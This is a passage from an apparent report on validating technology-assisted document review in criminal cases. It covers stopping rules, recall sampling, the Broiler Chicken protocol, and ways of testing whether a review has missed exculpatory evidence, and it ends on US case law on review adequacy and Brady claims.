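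A long run without a hit is also weak evidence. Suppose one in 20,000 of the remaining documents is exculpatory, and the ranking is no better than chance at finding them. The probability that 1,000 documents in a row contain none is

(1 − 1/20,000)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

The team would see such a run, with no exculpatory documents in it, 95% of the time if some remained and 100% of the time if none did, so the run tells it almost nothing about whether any remain. To reduce the chance of missing them all from 95% to 5%, the team would have to read about 60,000 documents. In the fraud example, with 30 exculpatory documents among 3.6 million, it would have to read about 340,000, nearly as many as in the review so far.

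The ranking can also be worse than chance if reviewers have labelled exculpatory documents as negative, and a rule can then stop the review even earlier. This undermines CMH too, because it is cautious only if the ranking does at least as well as random order. Even with a decent ranking, a rule can stop too early. Repke and colleagues saw many curves flatten and then rise again, probably because the ranking had reached a new cluster of relevant documents, and most rules stopped the review during the flat stretch. Discovery levelled off in the same way in one of the simulations of exculpatory evidence described earlier.

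A separate search for exculpatory documents helps by keeping incriminating ones out of the count. A stopping rule can work even when relevant documents are rare. Some of Cormack and Grossman's 249 topics had only a handful of relevant documents among 528,256, and the knee method still reached 70% recall on almost all of them. But each topic had a definite subject, and the researchers could count only relevant documents that earlier searches had found, so they couldn't tell whether the knee method missed any others.

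Suppose the search for exculpatory documents finds ten in the first 500 and then no more. The knee method would stop the review after another 7,300 documents. If the other 30 exculpatory documents were scattered at random among the 3.6 million unread ones, there would be a 94% chance that none of them was in those 7,300.

A statistical guarantee would avoid this, but it would require an impractical amount of reading. Under the CMH rule, a team that had found ten exculpatory documents and wanted 95% confidence that it had reached 80% recall would have to show that fewer than three remained. To do so, it would have to read 63% of the unread documents, or about 2.3 million, without finding another exculpatory one. The target method starts by finding ten exculpatory documents through random sampling, which would mean reading nearly a million documents.

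### Checking until the result is good

Teams often read until relevant documents become scarce, sample the unread ones, and return to training the software if the sample contains too many relevant documents. *Evaluate Classifier*, a set of instructions from the software company Reveal, tells users to repeat this sampling, called an elusion test, after retraining and then reassess whether the rate of relevant documents is acceptable. A team that repeats the test may stop at the first good result, even if that result is due to chance.

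Suppose one in 500 unread documents is relevant, and the team will stop if a random sample of 1,000 contains none. With a single sample, the team has about a 14% chance of wrongly stopping. If it retrains the model and draws a new sample after each failed test, and retraining changes little, the chance of wrongly stopping within five tests is 52%.

Webber, Bagdouri and colleagues described this kind of bias in *Sequential testing in classifier evaluation yields biased estimates of effectiveness* (2013). Lewis and colleagues prove that it also arises when a team keeps one sample and recalculates recall after every batch. In their example, every document in a large collection is relevant and the goal is 50% recall. With a sample of ten documents, the team stops when it has found five of them. On average, the fifth of ten random documents lies five elevenths of the way through the collection,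 so average recall is about 45%. With a sample of 100, it would be 49.5%. Reusing one large sample can therefore cause little bias, while repeated tests on small new samples can be badly misleading.

One remedy is to fix the stopping point before the search starts. A team that commits to stopping at the 28th of 30 sampled documents can't choose to stop when the results happen to look good. If the team wants to run several tests, it can make each one stricter. In the example, one test with a 5% chance of wrongly passing needs about 1,500 documents. Five tests with a 1% chance each keep the total risk within 5%, but each test needs about 2,300 documents.

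An ordinary 95% confidence interval is reliable if the team calculates it once, at a time that doesn't depend on the results. A confidence sequence is a series of wider intervals, one for each point in the review, and in 95% of reviews every interval contains the true recall. The team can therefore check as often as it likes and stop when the lower end of the interval passes its recall target. Gray and Lewis (2023) proposed the method for document review in *Evaluating One-Phase Technology-Assisted Review with Confidence Sequences* and acknowledged that it needs large samples.

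A small sample is still an inadequate test for exculpatory documents, because they are so rare that the team would almost always pass at the first attempt.

### A separate rule for exculpatory documents

When searching for relevant documents in general, a prosecutor who is able to review a random sample should use a stopping rule with a statistical guarantee. Such a rule works with any tool, and the court can check the arithmetic. The knee method can signal that it may be time to test, but a set number of irrelevant documents in a row should never end a review by itself. Lewis and colleagues treat overshooting the target as a drawback, partly because a company that must hand over 80% of its relevant documents may not want to hand over 90%. That reason doesn't apply to a prosecutor, whose duty covers everything that meets the disclosure test.

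No practical stopping rule guarantees that a review has found every exculpatory document, so it is better to combine several conditions. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026) did this when screening 15,808 research records. Each of two screeners stopped only after they had found every record already known to be important, read at least 10% of the collection, read at least twice as many records as were estimated to be relevant, and then seen 50 irrelevant records in a row.

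A prosecution team could adapt this for each kind of exculpatory evidence, such as alibi or witness bias. Before ending a search, the team would have to find every document of that kind it already knew about, read a minimum number of documents fixed in advance, and go through a long run without finding another relevant one. A lawyer who knows the defence case should also agree to stop. The team should acknowledge how little such a run proves. If the documents are read in random order, even 10,000 misses in a row rule out only a rate above about one in 3,300, at the 95% confidence level. That could still leave more than 1,000 exculpatory documents unread.

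*Confidence-Based Stopping Methods for Systematic Reviews* (2026) suggests instead that people stop when they have enough evidence for the decision they need to make. That may suit medical research, where one more study often leaves the answer unchanged. It would be dangerous in a prosecution, because the evidence of guilt can look sufficient long before anyone finds evidence that helps the defendant, such as an alibi.

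The team should write down its stopping rule before the review starts. *Artificial Intelligence and Automation in Evidence Synthesis* examined 96 research reviews that had excluded records automatically and found that 57 did not state their stopping criteria. English prosecutors can put the rule in the Disclosure Management Document and record each check, including those that failed.

### When to reopen a finished review

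A review can become inadequate without any change in the documents. If the number of exculpatory documents in the fraud case rises from 40 to 60 as the defence becomes clearer, and the team has recognised none of the new ones, recall drops from 25% to 17%. Section 7A of the 1996 Act requires prosecutors to keep disclosure under review until the case ends, and particularly after they receive a defence statement. The events that should reopen a search include the following:

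| Event | Example | What the team should do |
|---|---|---|
| Defence statement | The manager names a colleague who used his login | Search for that colleague and for the manager's movements at each approval |
| New issue | A witness turns out to have a grudge against the manager | Search for earlier disputes between them |
| Changed charge | Prosecutors add a second supplier | Repeat the relevance review and every exculpatory search |
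| New data | Staff find containers that never loaded | Load the files and run every existing search on them |

If the charge or the defence changes, the team has to recheck the documents it rejected and relabel any random sample it used to estimate recall, because a document that was irrelevant before may now be relevant. If the change comes shortly before trial, the prosecutor may have to ask the court for more time.

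## Measuring what the review missed

When a review stops, the team knows how many relevant documents it found, but it has to use validation to estimate how many it missed. In the fraud example, we already know that the 3,600,000 unread documents include 40,000 relevant ones, 30 of them exculpatory, so we can compare each validation method's estimates with the true numbers.

### The elusion test

Teams that use continuous active learning (CAL) often sample only the unread documents, according to ACEDS. Someone labels the sample, and the team scales up the result:

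elusion rate ≈ relevant documents in the sample ÷ sample size

missed documents ≈ elusion rate × number of unread documents

recall ≈ documents found ÷ (documents found + missed documents)

In the fraud case, a sample of 3,000 documents should contain about 33 relevant ones. If it contains exactly 33, the elusion rate is 1.1%, which gives an estimate of 39,600 missed documents and a correct recall figure of 80% (160,000 ÷ 199,600).

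Some teams stop after the first line and report only the elusion rate. But the share of relevant documents that a review missed also depends on how many there were to find:

share missed = elusion rate × unread documents ÷ relevant documents in the collection

If the collection in the fraud case had held only 50,000 relevant documents, the same elusion rate would mean the review had missed 40,000 of them, and recall would be 20% instead of 80%.

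Even the full calculation leaves out relevant documents that people misread. With the weaker readers from the earlier example, who recognised only 70% of the relevant documents they read, the elusion test would give a recall of 112,000 ÷ 151,600, or 74%, instead of the true 56%.

Gaps of this size occur in practice. In the opioid study, the human team's elusion sample contained no relevant documents, so the standard check gave 100% recall. Cameron points out that the blind sample of the whole collection put recall at 64%. ACEDS also lists five results from the comparison of two tools on Irish litigation documents. In each, the elusion-based figure was 16 to 36 percentage points higher than one based on a fuller sample, with the largest gap between 91% and 55%. The article's author advises plaintiffs, who benefit from stricter tests, and picked these five results to make a point, but the results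 show how large the error can be.

### Sampling the whole collection

The direct method avoids this problem. The team draws a random sample from all four million documents, has someone label it afresh, and looks up what the review did with each relevant document:

recall ≈ relevant documents in the sample that the review found ÷ all relevant documents in the sample

Because the sample includes documents that reviewers read and rejected, it reveals their mistakes as well as the software's. The drawback is the amount of reading, which Dimm's *Confirming Recall Adequacy With Unbiased Multi-Stage Acceptance Testing* puts at about 400 documents divided by the prevalence. At 5% prevalence that is 8,000 documents, about 400 of them relevant. If the review had found 320 of the 400, recall would be 80%, give or take four points. Labelling the sample would take about 133 hours at a minute a document,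 a modest addition to the 400,000 documents the team has already read.

For exculpatory documents, which make up one in 100,000, the same rule requires a sample of 40 million documents, ten times the size of the collection.

A smaller test uses a sample of only about 12 divided by the prevalence, or 240 documents here. The sample should contain about 12 relevant documents, and the review passes only if it found all of them. Dimm warns that this test is likely to fail adequate reviews. A review with 80% recall has only a 7% chance of having found all 12 (0.8¹²). A team that fails will be tempted to draw new samples until one passes, which brings back the bias of repeated testing. Dimm's alternative has several stages designed to avoid that bias, and the number of documents people must read depends on the review's actual recall.

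Another shortcut, eRecall, estimates the total number of relevant documents from one sample and the number missed from another. In a separate article, Dimm shows that eRecall requires as much reading as the direct method to reach the same certainty. In the fraud case, two samples of 400 documents would contain about 20 and 4 relevant documents on average. By chance, they could instead contain 25 and 2, which would give a recall estimate of 93%, or 15 and 7, which would give 58%.

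### The Broiler Chicken protocol

US courts have begun to require a validation protocol designed for an antitrust case about chicken prices. Gilbert (2018) set out the protocol for every party in that case, *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation*. The court had appointed Grossman, the e-discovery researcher, as special master to deal with disputes about the searches.

The protocol uses stratified sampling. The team divides the documents into groups, samples each group separately, multiplies each result by the size of its group and adds up the totals. It works as follows:

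1. The team sorts the documents into those that reviewers accepted as relevant, those that reviewers read and rejected, and those that nobody read because the software excluded them.
2. It draws 500 random documents from the accepted group, 500 from the rejected group and 2,000 from the unread group.
3. It mixes the 3,000 together and removes every sign of where each came from and how anyone labelled it before.
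4. A lawyer who knows the case labels all 3,000.
5. The team estimates the number of relevant documents in each group and divides the number in the accepted group by the total.
6. The other side receives a table of the 3,000 labels, the recall estimate, and a copy of every relevant document in the sample that it did not already have, unless the document is privileged.

Applied to the fraud case with the readers who recognised only 70% of relevant documents, the results would look like this:

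| Group | Documents | Sample | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 112,000 | 500 | 500 | 112,000 |
| Read and rejected | 288,000 | 500 | 83 | 47,800 |
| Never read | 3,600,000 | 2,000 | 22 | 39,600 |

True recall is 112,000 ÷ 199,400, or 56%. The team also learns that it lost more relevant documents through misreading than through the ranking, so it should brief its reviewers again before changing the software. The protocol also applies to purely manual reviews, using 2,500 documents from the rejected group.

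Other courts have taken the same approach. In litigation over insulin prices, the pharmacy benefit company Express Scripts wanted to leave documents that had been through quality control out of its validation sample. The judge feared "opaque and potentially unreliable" recall figures and ordered the Broiler Chicken method for the full set, according to eDiscovery Today's *Informal Discovery Dispute as to TAR Implementation Resolved by Court* (2025). ACEDS describes a similar ruling against Uber. In an antitrust case against Zelis and several US health insurers, the parties' *Joint Progress Report* (2026) shows that by July 2026 they had agreed, without a ruling, to sample the same three groups, with 400 documents from each of the first two.

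### How precise the estimate is

A different random sample would have given a slightly different answer. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value for 95% of random samples. For the elusion sample of 3,000 with 33 relevant documents, the interval for the elusion rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.5%. In the original fraud example, where the readers made no mistakes, that gives a recall range of 74% to 85%.

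E-discovery firms often describe a sample by its margin of error instead of its size. Grossman and Cormack (2021), in *The eDiscovery Medicine Show*, explain that "±5% at a 95% confidence level" means a random sample of 385 documents. The 5% applies to the share of the sample that is relevant, and the margin for recall is several times larger. In the fraud case, 385 unread documents would contain about four relevant ones. A team that found four could say only that recall was between 63% and 94%.

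Small samples also tend to make a review's recall look higher than it is. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) gives an example in which a search has found 1,000 relevant documents and missed 3,000 others among 100,000 unretrieved documents, so true recall is 25%. If the team samples 100 retrieved and 100 unretrieved documents, its estimate of recall will average 31%. About one time in twenty, the unretrieved sample will contain nothing relevant, and the estimate will be 100%. Webber notes that people who evaluate their own search therefore have an incentive to take smaller samples.

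The accuracy of a confidence interval also depends on how it is calculated. The traditional method assumes that errors follow a symmetrical bell curve. In Webber's simulations of legal reviews, its "95%" intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time. For one search in the 2009 TREC experiments, with an estimated recall of 78%, it produced a range from 49% to 107%.

Webber tested nine methods and recommends one based on the beta-binomial distribution. The method uses the sample results to calculate how probable each possible number of relevant documents is in the retrieved pile and in the unretrieved pile. It then draws a number from each distribution thousands of times, calculates recall for each pair, and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. For the TREC search, this gave a range from 45% to 93%. In the simulated legal reviews, the intervals contained the true recall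 95% of the time, as they should, but were 28 percentage points wide on average. A team that wants a narrower interval has to label more documents, and Webber found that drawing about 80% of the sample from the unretrieved pile works well in most conditions.

The lower end of the confidence interval is the useful number for a prosecutor, since a sample that gives an estimated recall of 80% can have a lower bound of only 63%.

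### When the person labelling the sample is wrong

A confidence interval accounts for chance in which documents are sampled, but not for mistakes in labelling them. Suppose the elusion sample of 3,000 contains 33 relevant documents and the person labelling it overlooks 11 of them. The estimate of recall rises from 80% to 86%. Now suppose that person finds all 33 but also wrongly marks 1% of the irrelevant documents as relevant. That adds about 30 documents to the count, and the estimate falls to 68%. An error rate of 1% has such a large effect because irrelevant documents outnumber relevant ones by about ninety to one in the unread set.

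A second lawyer can remove the false alarms with little work by checking every document that the first one marked relevant. But checking only those documents would correct the errors that lower the estimate and leave those that raise it, so the second lawyer should also read a random sample of the documents that the first one rejected.

Reviewers who know where a sample came from make a worse kind of error, because they lean toward the label they expect. Someone labeling documents from the discard pile knows that the expected label is "irrelevant" and that a different one means more work for colleagues. Grossman and Cormack compare such reviewers to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up unconscious cues from questioners who knew the answers. The Broiler Chicken protocol therefore mixes the three groups of documents before anyone labels them.

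Blind labelling usually produces lower scores, and comparisons have to allow for that. If one expert read an entire collection and a second expert's labels served as the answer key, Grossman and Cormack would expect recall and precision of only about 65% each, because the two experts would disagree about the rest. If three experts voted on each document, the figures might rise to 75%. A review that scores 70% in a blind test may therefore be better than one that scores 90% on its own team's labels.

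### Losses before the test begins

Every test so far starts from documents that reached the ranking stage. By then, many relevant documents may already be gone. Suppose that the devices in the fraud case hold 200,000 relevant documents and that each stage of the review loses some of those that reach it:

| Stage | Share kept | Relevant documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Processing | 95% | 190,000 |
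| Keyword filtering | 70% | 133,000 |
| Ranking | 80% | 106,400 |
| Human reading | 85% | 90,440 |

No stage looks disastrous, but only 45% of the relevant documents survive all four (0.95 × 0.70 × 0.80 × 0.85). The recall that the team reports depends on where it draws its sample:

| Where the sample comes from | Recall |
|---|---|
| Documents that the ranking set aside (elusion test) | 77% |
| All documents that reached the ranking (Broiler Chicken protocol) | 68% |
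| All documents in the index | 48% |
| All files on the devices | 45% |

All four calculations are correct, and a prosecutor could truthfully report any of them as "the recall of the review". The 70% for keywords is generous. Grossman and Cormack cite three years of TREC experiments in which search terms averaged 57%, 22% and 24% recall. They also describe a 2013 case about Biomet's hip implants. The court concluded that the process had missed "a comparatively modest number of documents", although the search terms alone had missed about 40% of the relevant ones.

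The Broiler Chicken order has the same gap. It defines the collection as what remains after keywords and other filters, and states that the protocol "assumes" this collection is already adequate. For the earlier stages, it requires the parties to disclose files they could not process and say whether their search software ignored any characters. These disclosures are useful, and the second might have exposed the full-stop problem at the Serious Fraud Office, but they don't produce a recall figure. The Zelis parties also allow search terms before the ranking and measure recall only afterwards. They must discuss new terms if the agreed ones turn out to miss relevant material, but someone has to notice this first.

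A prosecutor can cover files missing from the index by drawing the direct sample from a list of every file on the seized devices, including those inside containers. In the fraud case, the sample would still be about 8,000 documents. Some will need a different program or a password to open, and those are the most likely to be missing from the index.

Exculpatory documents are probably missed more often than the table suggests, because prosecutors usually write search terms and training labels with the allegation in mind. If keywords kept 40% of them, ranking kept 50% of those, and readers kept 60% of what remained, 12% would be left, or about five of the 40. These percentages are guesses, since nobody has measured the real ones.

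### Why random samples fail for exculpatory documents

The chance that a random sample includes at least one exculpatory document is

1 − (1 − n/N)ᵐ

where n is the sample size, N is the number of unread documents and m is the number of exculpatory documents among them. With a sample of 3,000, 3,600,000 unread documents and 30 exculpatory ones, the chance is about 2.5%. The sample that measured recall for relevant documents to within six points will therefore almost always contain no exculpatory documents at all.

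Finding no exculpatory documents in the sample rules out very little. When a sample of n documents contains none of the kind sought, the 95% upper limit on their share of the whole set is about 3/n. For a sample of 3,000, that limit is 0.1%, or about 3,600 exculpatory documents in the unread set. Since the review found ten, its recall for exculpatory documents could be anything from 0.3% to 100%. The estimate would also be poor if the sample happened to include one of the 30 exculpatory documents in the unread set, because scaling up would give 1,200, forty times the true number.

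Larger samples improve matters slowly:

| Sample | Reading time at a minute each | Relevant documents expected | Chance of at least one exculpatory document | Most that could remain if it contains none (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 50 hours | 33 | 2.5% | 3,600 |
| 30,000 | 500 hours | 333 | 22% | 360 |
| 100,000 | 1,667 hours | 1,111 | 57% | 106 |
| 340,000 | 5,667 hours | 3,778 | 95% | 30 |

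Even the largest of these samples would contain only about three of the 30 exculpatory documents on average. The table's figures also hold only if the reader recognises every exculpatory document in the sample. If readers recognise 70% of them, the sample must be about 490,000 documents to give the same 95% chance.

Random sampling can reliably measure a review's recall for relevant material but not for rare exculpatory material. A court that hears only the recall for relevant material may easily assume that it applies to exculpatory material too.

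### Testing for exculpatory documents in other ways

A random sample will not contain enough exculpatory documents to measure how many the review missed, so the team has to search for them deliberately or add test documents of its own. The available methods can show that a review failed, but not that it succeeded.

**Weighted sampling** concentrates on places where exculpatory evidence is likely to be. Suppose 60,000 of the unread documents are messages that the finance manager, or the colleague he says used his login, sent or received in the weeks around the approvals, and that 20 of the 30 exculpatory documents are among them. A random sample of 3,000 of those messages would have a 64% chance of including at least one exculpatory document, compared with 2.5% for a sample of the same size from the whole unread set. The team could also read all 60,000 in about 1,000 hours. But the method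 depends on guessing correctly where the evidence is. If only one of the 30 were in that group, the chance would be 5%, and finding nothing in the sample would not show whether the other 3,540,000 documents contain exculpatory evidence.

Scores from a separate exculpatory search are a better guide for weighting the sample than scores from the relevance ranking. Using the relevance scores would be a mistake, since the exculpatory documents are still unread because that ranking put them low. Yang and colleagues describe methods that build random selection into the tool's training, so that the same documents serve for training, review and estimating recall. These methods make the search less efficient, and many teams can't use them because their commercial software limits which training methods they can use.

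**Seeded tests** avoid the problem of rarity because the team decides how many exculpatory documents to plant. Someone adds 30 to a copy of the data, and the team runs the whole review on that copy and counts how many the review finds. If it finds all 30, the team can be 95% confident that its process finds more than 90% of documents like them. If it finds 24, the 95% confidence interval is 61% to 92%. The team can also trace where the review lost the other six, which a random sample of the unread set would not reveal. The seeds have to go in before processing, because if they are added after the keyword filter, the test covers only the ranking and the readers.

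The test is limited because it only measures how well the review finds documents like the seeds. Whoever writes the seeds has already thought of that kind of evidence, and the team has probably written a search for it. A defence that nobody thought of will be missing from both the searches and the test. Real documents from closed cases, with the names changed, make a harder test than invented messages, especially if a defence lawyer chooses them and the reviewers don't know which they are. The test copy must stay separate from the real review, because a CAL tool learns from each seed that reviewers label.

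Documents that reach the team from another source can also serve as seeds. If a witness hands over an email that helps the defendant and should also be on the seized devices, the team can check whether its review found it. Such documents are few, but nobody wrote them to be easy to find. The ten exculpatory documents that the review found can't serve as seeds, because the process is already known to find them.

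**A second search** allows the team to estimate how many documents both searches missed. Ecologists use the same method to count animals, as Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, explain; it goes back to a study of fish in a Danish fjord in 1896. If two searches are independent,

total ≈ found by the first × found by the second ÷ found by both

Suppose the first search found 10 exculpatory documents and the second found 12, three of which the first had also found. The estimated total is 10 × 12 ÷ 3, or 40. Together the searches found 19, so about 21 remain unfound. Numbers this small make the estimate unreliable. It would be 60 if the overlap were two documents and 30 if it were four. Webster and Kemp also show that widely used versions of the formula often underestimate the total.

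A bigger difficulty is that the two searches may not be independent. Two searches that use the same index and similar keywords will find the same easy documents. If the first search had also found eight of the 12, the formula would give a total of 15 instead of the true 26, and suggest that only one was left to find. Both searches would miss a document in a container that never opened, and the estimate would not account for it. Conversely, a second searcher who deliberately avoids the places the first one searched will reduce the overlap and inflate the total.

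Bron and colleagues adapted a related formula, Chao's estimator, to technology-assisted review (TAR). The basic formula squares the number of documents that only one of several searches found, then divides by twice the number that exactly two found. If only one search found each of eight documents and exactly two found each of another four, the estimate is eight more documents still to be found. In simulations, a cautious version that used the 95% confidence interval achieved about the same recall as earlier stopping methods with less reading. Those simulations concerned relevant documents in general, and estimates based on a handful of exculpatory ones would be much less reliable.

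**A search on behalf of the defence** may be the most useful check, though it is the least mathematical. A lawyer from outside the prosecution team gets the defence statement, access to everything in the index and a fixed time, say 40 hours, to build the best case for acquittal from documents the review passed over. Unlike a person labelling a random sample, this lawyer can follow a lead, for example from the parents' evening to the manager's phone records and then to the colleague who stayed late. A language model instructed to look for evidence that helps the defence could first go through the unread documents and suggest where to start.

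If a searcher finds even one exculpatory document that the review missed, the review was incomplete, and the document usually points to a kind of evidence it handled badly. Finding nothing is much weaker evidence that the review was complete, because the result depends on the searcher's skill and effort, and searchers judge their own success poorly. In one experiment that Grossman and Cormack cite, most participants thought they had found 51% to 60% of the relevant documents, but the average was 7%. The searcher may also share the prosecution's assumptions, particularly if they work for the same agency, and can't look for evidence supporting a defence that the defendant has not yet revealed.

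If the budget covers only two of these checks, seeded tests and a defence search are the best pair. Seeded tests check every stage of the review for the kinds of evidence people expect, and a defence search has some chance of finding others.

### Whether a recall target means anything in a criminal case

Lawyers in civil cases often negotiate a recall target. Express Scripts agreed to aim for at least 70%, and the judge accepted this as reasonable without making it binding. Under the Zelis protocol, a party that trains its model and then applies it to the remaining documents must reach at least 70% recall. A target gives both sides something to check and prevents long arguments about whether to keep reading.

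The Broiler Chicken order describes a blind recall estimate of 70% to 80% as "consistent with, but not the sole indicator of, an adequate" review. A figure above or below that range does not settle whether the review was adequate, because it also matters whether the missed documents are new and important or merely repeat what the other side already has. Grossman and Cormack go further and argue that a claim of "75% recall" is not in itself evidence that a particular search was reasonable. Researchers developed recall to compare search methods under the same conditions.

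The best argument for relying on a target is that the missing documents rarely contain anything new. EDRM's *FOMO and eDiscovery* (2019), which gives the view of parties that must hand over documents, says the discard pile "rarely, if ever" contains anything significant. It relies on work by Herbert Roitblat, an e-discovery researcher. In *FOMO* (2021), Roitblat reasons that a fact absent from a large number of relevant documents must be rare, and is therefore unlikely to appear in the smaller number that the review missed.

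In the fraud case, the team found 160,000 relevant documents and missed 40,000. If none of the documents found mentions a fact, then with 95% confidence the fact appears in no more than about one relevant document in 53,000. At that rate, there is a 53% chance that at least one of the missed documents mentions it. Roitblat multiplies this by the 5% chance that a fact so common would be absent from the documents found. He concludes that the missed documents will contain something new in about 2.6% of cases or fewer.

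That figure does not apply to a fact recorded in a single document. At 80% recall, such a document has a 20% chance of being missed, even if the software treats it like any other relevant document. A fact recorded in two documents has a 4% chance of being lost, and a fact recorded in four has a chance of less than 0.2%. If each of the 40 exculpatory documents contained a fact found nowhere else, an even-handed review with 80% recall would lose about eight of those facts, and a review that ranked exculpatory documents low would lose more.

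Roitblat's experiments don't test this situation. In one, a search with 81% recall found all 100 topics in a set of 1,676 social media messages, but even the rarest topic appeared in about four messages. The other used almost 12 million web pages in 64 categories, the rarest of which had about 17 pages. The lawyers in the 1985 train accident experiment were satisfied with 20% recall because they thought they had 75%, so their satisfaction doesn't support Roitblat's suggestion that 20% may have been enough for their needs.

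Roitblat accepts that further searching may turn up a new fact, and compares it to buying a lottery ticket that might win nothing or might win the case. In a civil dispute, the parties can argue about whether more searching is worthwhile. The analogy works badly for a prosecution, because the prosecutor decides whether to keep searching and the defendant suffers if the search ends too soon.

The disclosure test applies to each document and sets no percentage to reach. A prosecutor who has found only 80% of the exculpatory material has therefore failed, perhaps excusably, to disclose the rest. No one could verify an 80% target for exculpatory documents anyway, for the same reasons that random sampling fails.

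A recall figure for relevant documents is still useful because it can show that a review has failed. If a blind sample from the devices puts recall at 45%, the review has gone badly wrong and has almost certainly missed exculpatory documents along with other relevant ones. The prosecutor should then find the stage that lost them and repeat it. If the figure is 80%, the prosecutor can tell the court that the search for relevant material worked reasonably well, but should report separately which kinds of exculpatory evidence the team searched for, how many planted documents it found and what the defence-minded search found.

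## Who must prove that the review was adequate

No general rule in the United States or in England and Wales requires prosecutors to take a blind sample, plant test documents or let an outsider search for defence evidence. Whether a court examines the quality of a review therefore depends on who has to raise the subject and what they have to prove. Parties in American civil cases have argued about this since 2012, so most of the case law on technology-assisted review (TAR) comes from those cases.

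### What civil courts ask of a review

In a US civil case, a lawyer signs each response to the other side's request for documents. Under Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, the signature certifies that the lawyer has made a reasonable inquiry and believes that the response complies with the rules. A judge must penalise a lawyer who certifies wrongly without a good excuse. Law360's *Discovery Ruling Shows How Extant Rules Mesh With AI Tools* notes that the rule covers every signed response, including those based on a language model's decisions. But the lawyer doesn't have to tell the other side what recall the review achieved.

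Magistrate Judge Andrew Peck applied the rule in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe* (2012), the decision approving TAR discussed earlier. Women who had worked for a public relations firm were suing it for sex discrimination, in a case involving about three million emails. The plaintiffs argued that the firm's lawyers could not certify a production as complete if software had selected it. Peck answered that no lawyer could honestly certify that in a case of that size, whatever the search method, and that Rule 26(g) did not require it. According to Mondaq's *Guardrails Before Greenlights*, he wrote that computer-assisted review "should be seriously considered for use in large-data-volume cases". The firm had made his decision easier by offering to show the plaintiffs the documents it used to train the software, including those it had labelled irrelevant.

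In *Hyles v. New York City* (2016), Pauline Hyles, who was suing the city for discrimination, wanted it to search its documents using technology-assisted review (TAR). The city preferred keywords. Judge Peck agreed with Hyles that TAR would probably work better, but he refused to impose it. He reasoned that the party holding the documents is normally best placed to decide how to search them, and that the law requires a reasonable and proportionate search, which need not be the best one available. He added that refusing to use TAR might one day become unreasonable.

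A party that suspects the other side's search was poor can ask how it was done. Lawyers call this "discovery on discovery", and judges dislike it because it costs money without revealing anything about the dispute. Under *Taylor v. Google* (2024), a party must show a specific deficiency to get this information.

*Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in the summer of 2026, applied that standard to a language model. *Court greenlights generative AI for document review* (Peck, 2026) calls it the first federal decision to accept generative AI for the final decision on which documents to hand over. LinkedIn searched employees' files with 25 search strings and ran the matching documents through aiR, the language-model tool in the opioid study. People checked only samples from each category. The plaintiffs, who accuse LinkedIn of monopolising its market, wanted the tool to read everything. They also wanted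 the elusion estimate, the error rate and the number of people checking the model's work.

Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler denied all of the plaintiffs' requests. They had not shown that any of the 25 search strings was too narrow, and without the strings LinkedIn would have had to feed several terabytes into the tool. Their only complaint about the model's work was that its target set came to 204,444 documents, and a count alone is not a specific deficiency. Minerva26's *You Can't Compel What You Didn't Negotiate* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs raised no concerns when LinkedIn disclosed the strings in May, and that the parties' 2023 agreement required each side only to say if it was using TAR.

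This reasoning is circular in practice, because an elusion estimate is the ordinary way to find out whether a review missed much, and the plaintiffs could not get one until they showed that it had. New York Law Journal's *Court Evaluates Generative AI Review Under Established Discovery Principles* (2026) says that sampling and validation made LinkedIn's use of the tool defensible, but the plaintiffs never saw the figures. The one other way to show a deficiency is open to a party that already holds relevant documents, from a former employee or another company, and can run the disclosed strings on them. If the strings miss 30 of 100 documents, the party can cite that as a specific deficiency.

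Other civil courts have required less proof. The judge in the insulin litigation ordered blind sampling, and the Broiler Chicken protocol applied to every party before anyone had proved a failure. Parties can also agree on validation. In *James v. Cerebras Systems*, heard at about the same time by another magistrate judge in the LinkedIn court's district, the two sides agreed to exchange their prompts, validation calculations and elusion rates. If one side filters with search terms before using a model, the other may sample what the filter removed. Minerva26 concludes that a party should negotiate such terms at the start, because it won't get them later by asking a judge.

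*Schulte* doesn't bind other courts, and ComplexDiscovery's *Federal Magistrate Judge Treats LinkedIn’s Relativity aiR Workflow as TAR* reads it narrowly, as a decision about the data volumes and weak showing in that case. Paul Hastings' *When the AI Is the Reviewer* lists the testing of the tool, the prompts and the model's written explanations among the questions *Schulte* leaves open. For now, the usual position in civil cases is that the party holding the documents validates its work as it sees fit and the opponent has to find a fault.

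That position works badly in criminal cases. Companies in a civil dispute usually want documents from each other, so each has something to trade for the other's elusion rate, while a criminal defendant usually has little to offer a prosecutor. Civil plaintiffs can also question the other side's witnesses under oath before trial and demand documents from third parties, and this is how they find the gaps that *Taylor* requires them to show. Most American criminal defendants have much weaker versions of these powers.

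### What a convicted defendant has to prove

American courts mostly deal with undisclosed evidence after the trial. The Supreme Court set out the three elements of a *Brady* claim (favourable evidence, suppression and prejudice) in *Strickler v. Greene* (1999), and Chen notes that the defendant has to prove each one.

Tommy Strickler had been sentenced to death in Virginia for murder after a witness described the victim's abduction to the jury in vivid detail. His trial lawyers never received police notes and letters showing that the witness's memory had at first been poor. The Supreme Court agreed that Strickler had proved that these documents favoured him and that the state had suppressed them. It upheld the conviction because he had not shown a reasonable probability that they would have changed the result, and Virginia executed him a month later.

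A "reasonable probability" is less than an even chance, but enough to undermine confidence in the verdict. Defendants still usually fail to show it. In a study of 620 decisions summarised by NACDL, the American association of criminal defence lawyers, courts accepted that the prosecution had failed to disclose favourable information in 145 cases, yet the defendant lost 124 of them, or about six in seven. Garrett and Gershowitz (2026) observe in *The Brady Materiality Standard* that the reasonable probability test largely decides who gets relief, although nobody had studied how judges apply it. Defendants whose *Brady* claims succeeded had waited an average of ten years, according to *The Brady Database* by Garrett, Gershowitz and Teitcher.

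A claim can also fail because the evidence doesn't look favourable to the defendant. In *Harris v. Kuba* (2007), the prosecution's case rested on a victim who identified Harris as the man who shot him at a petrol station. Ballistics tests matched the bullets to those fired in a restaurant robbery three weeks later, and another suspect confessed to that robbery. An appeal court still held that prosecutors did not have to disclose the confession, because it concerned a different crime and did not bear directly on Harris's guilt.

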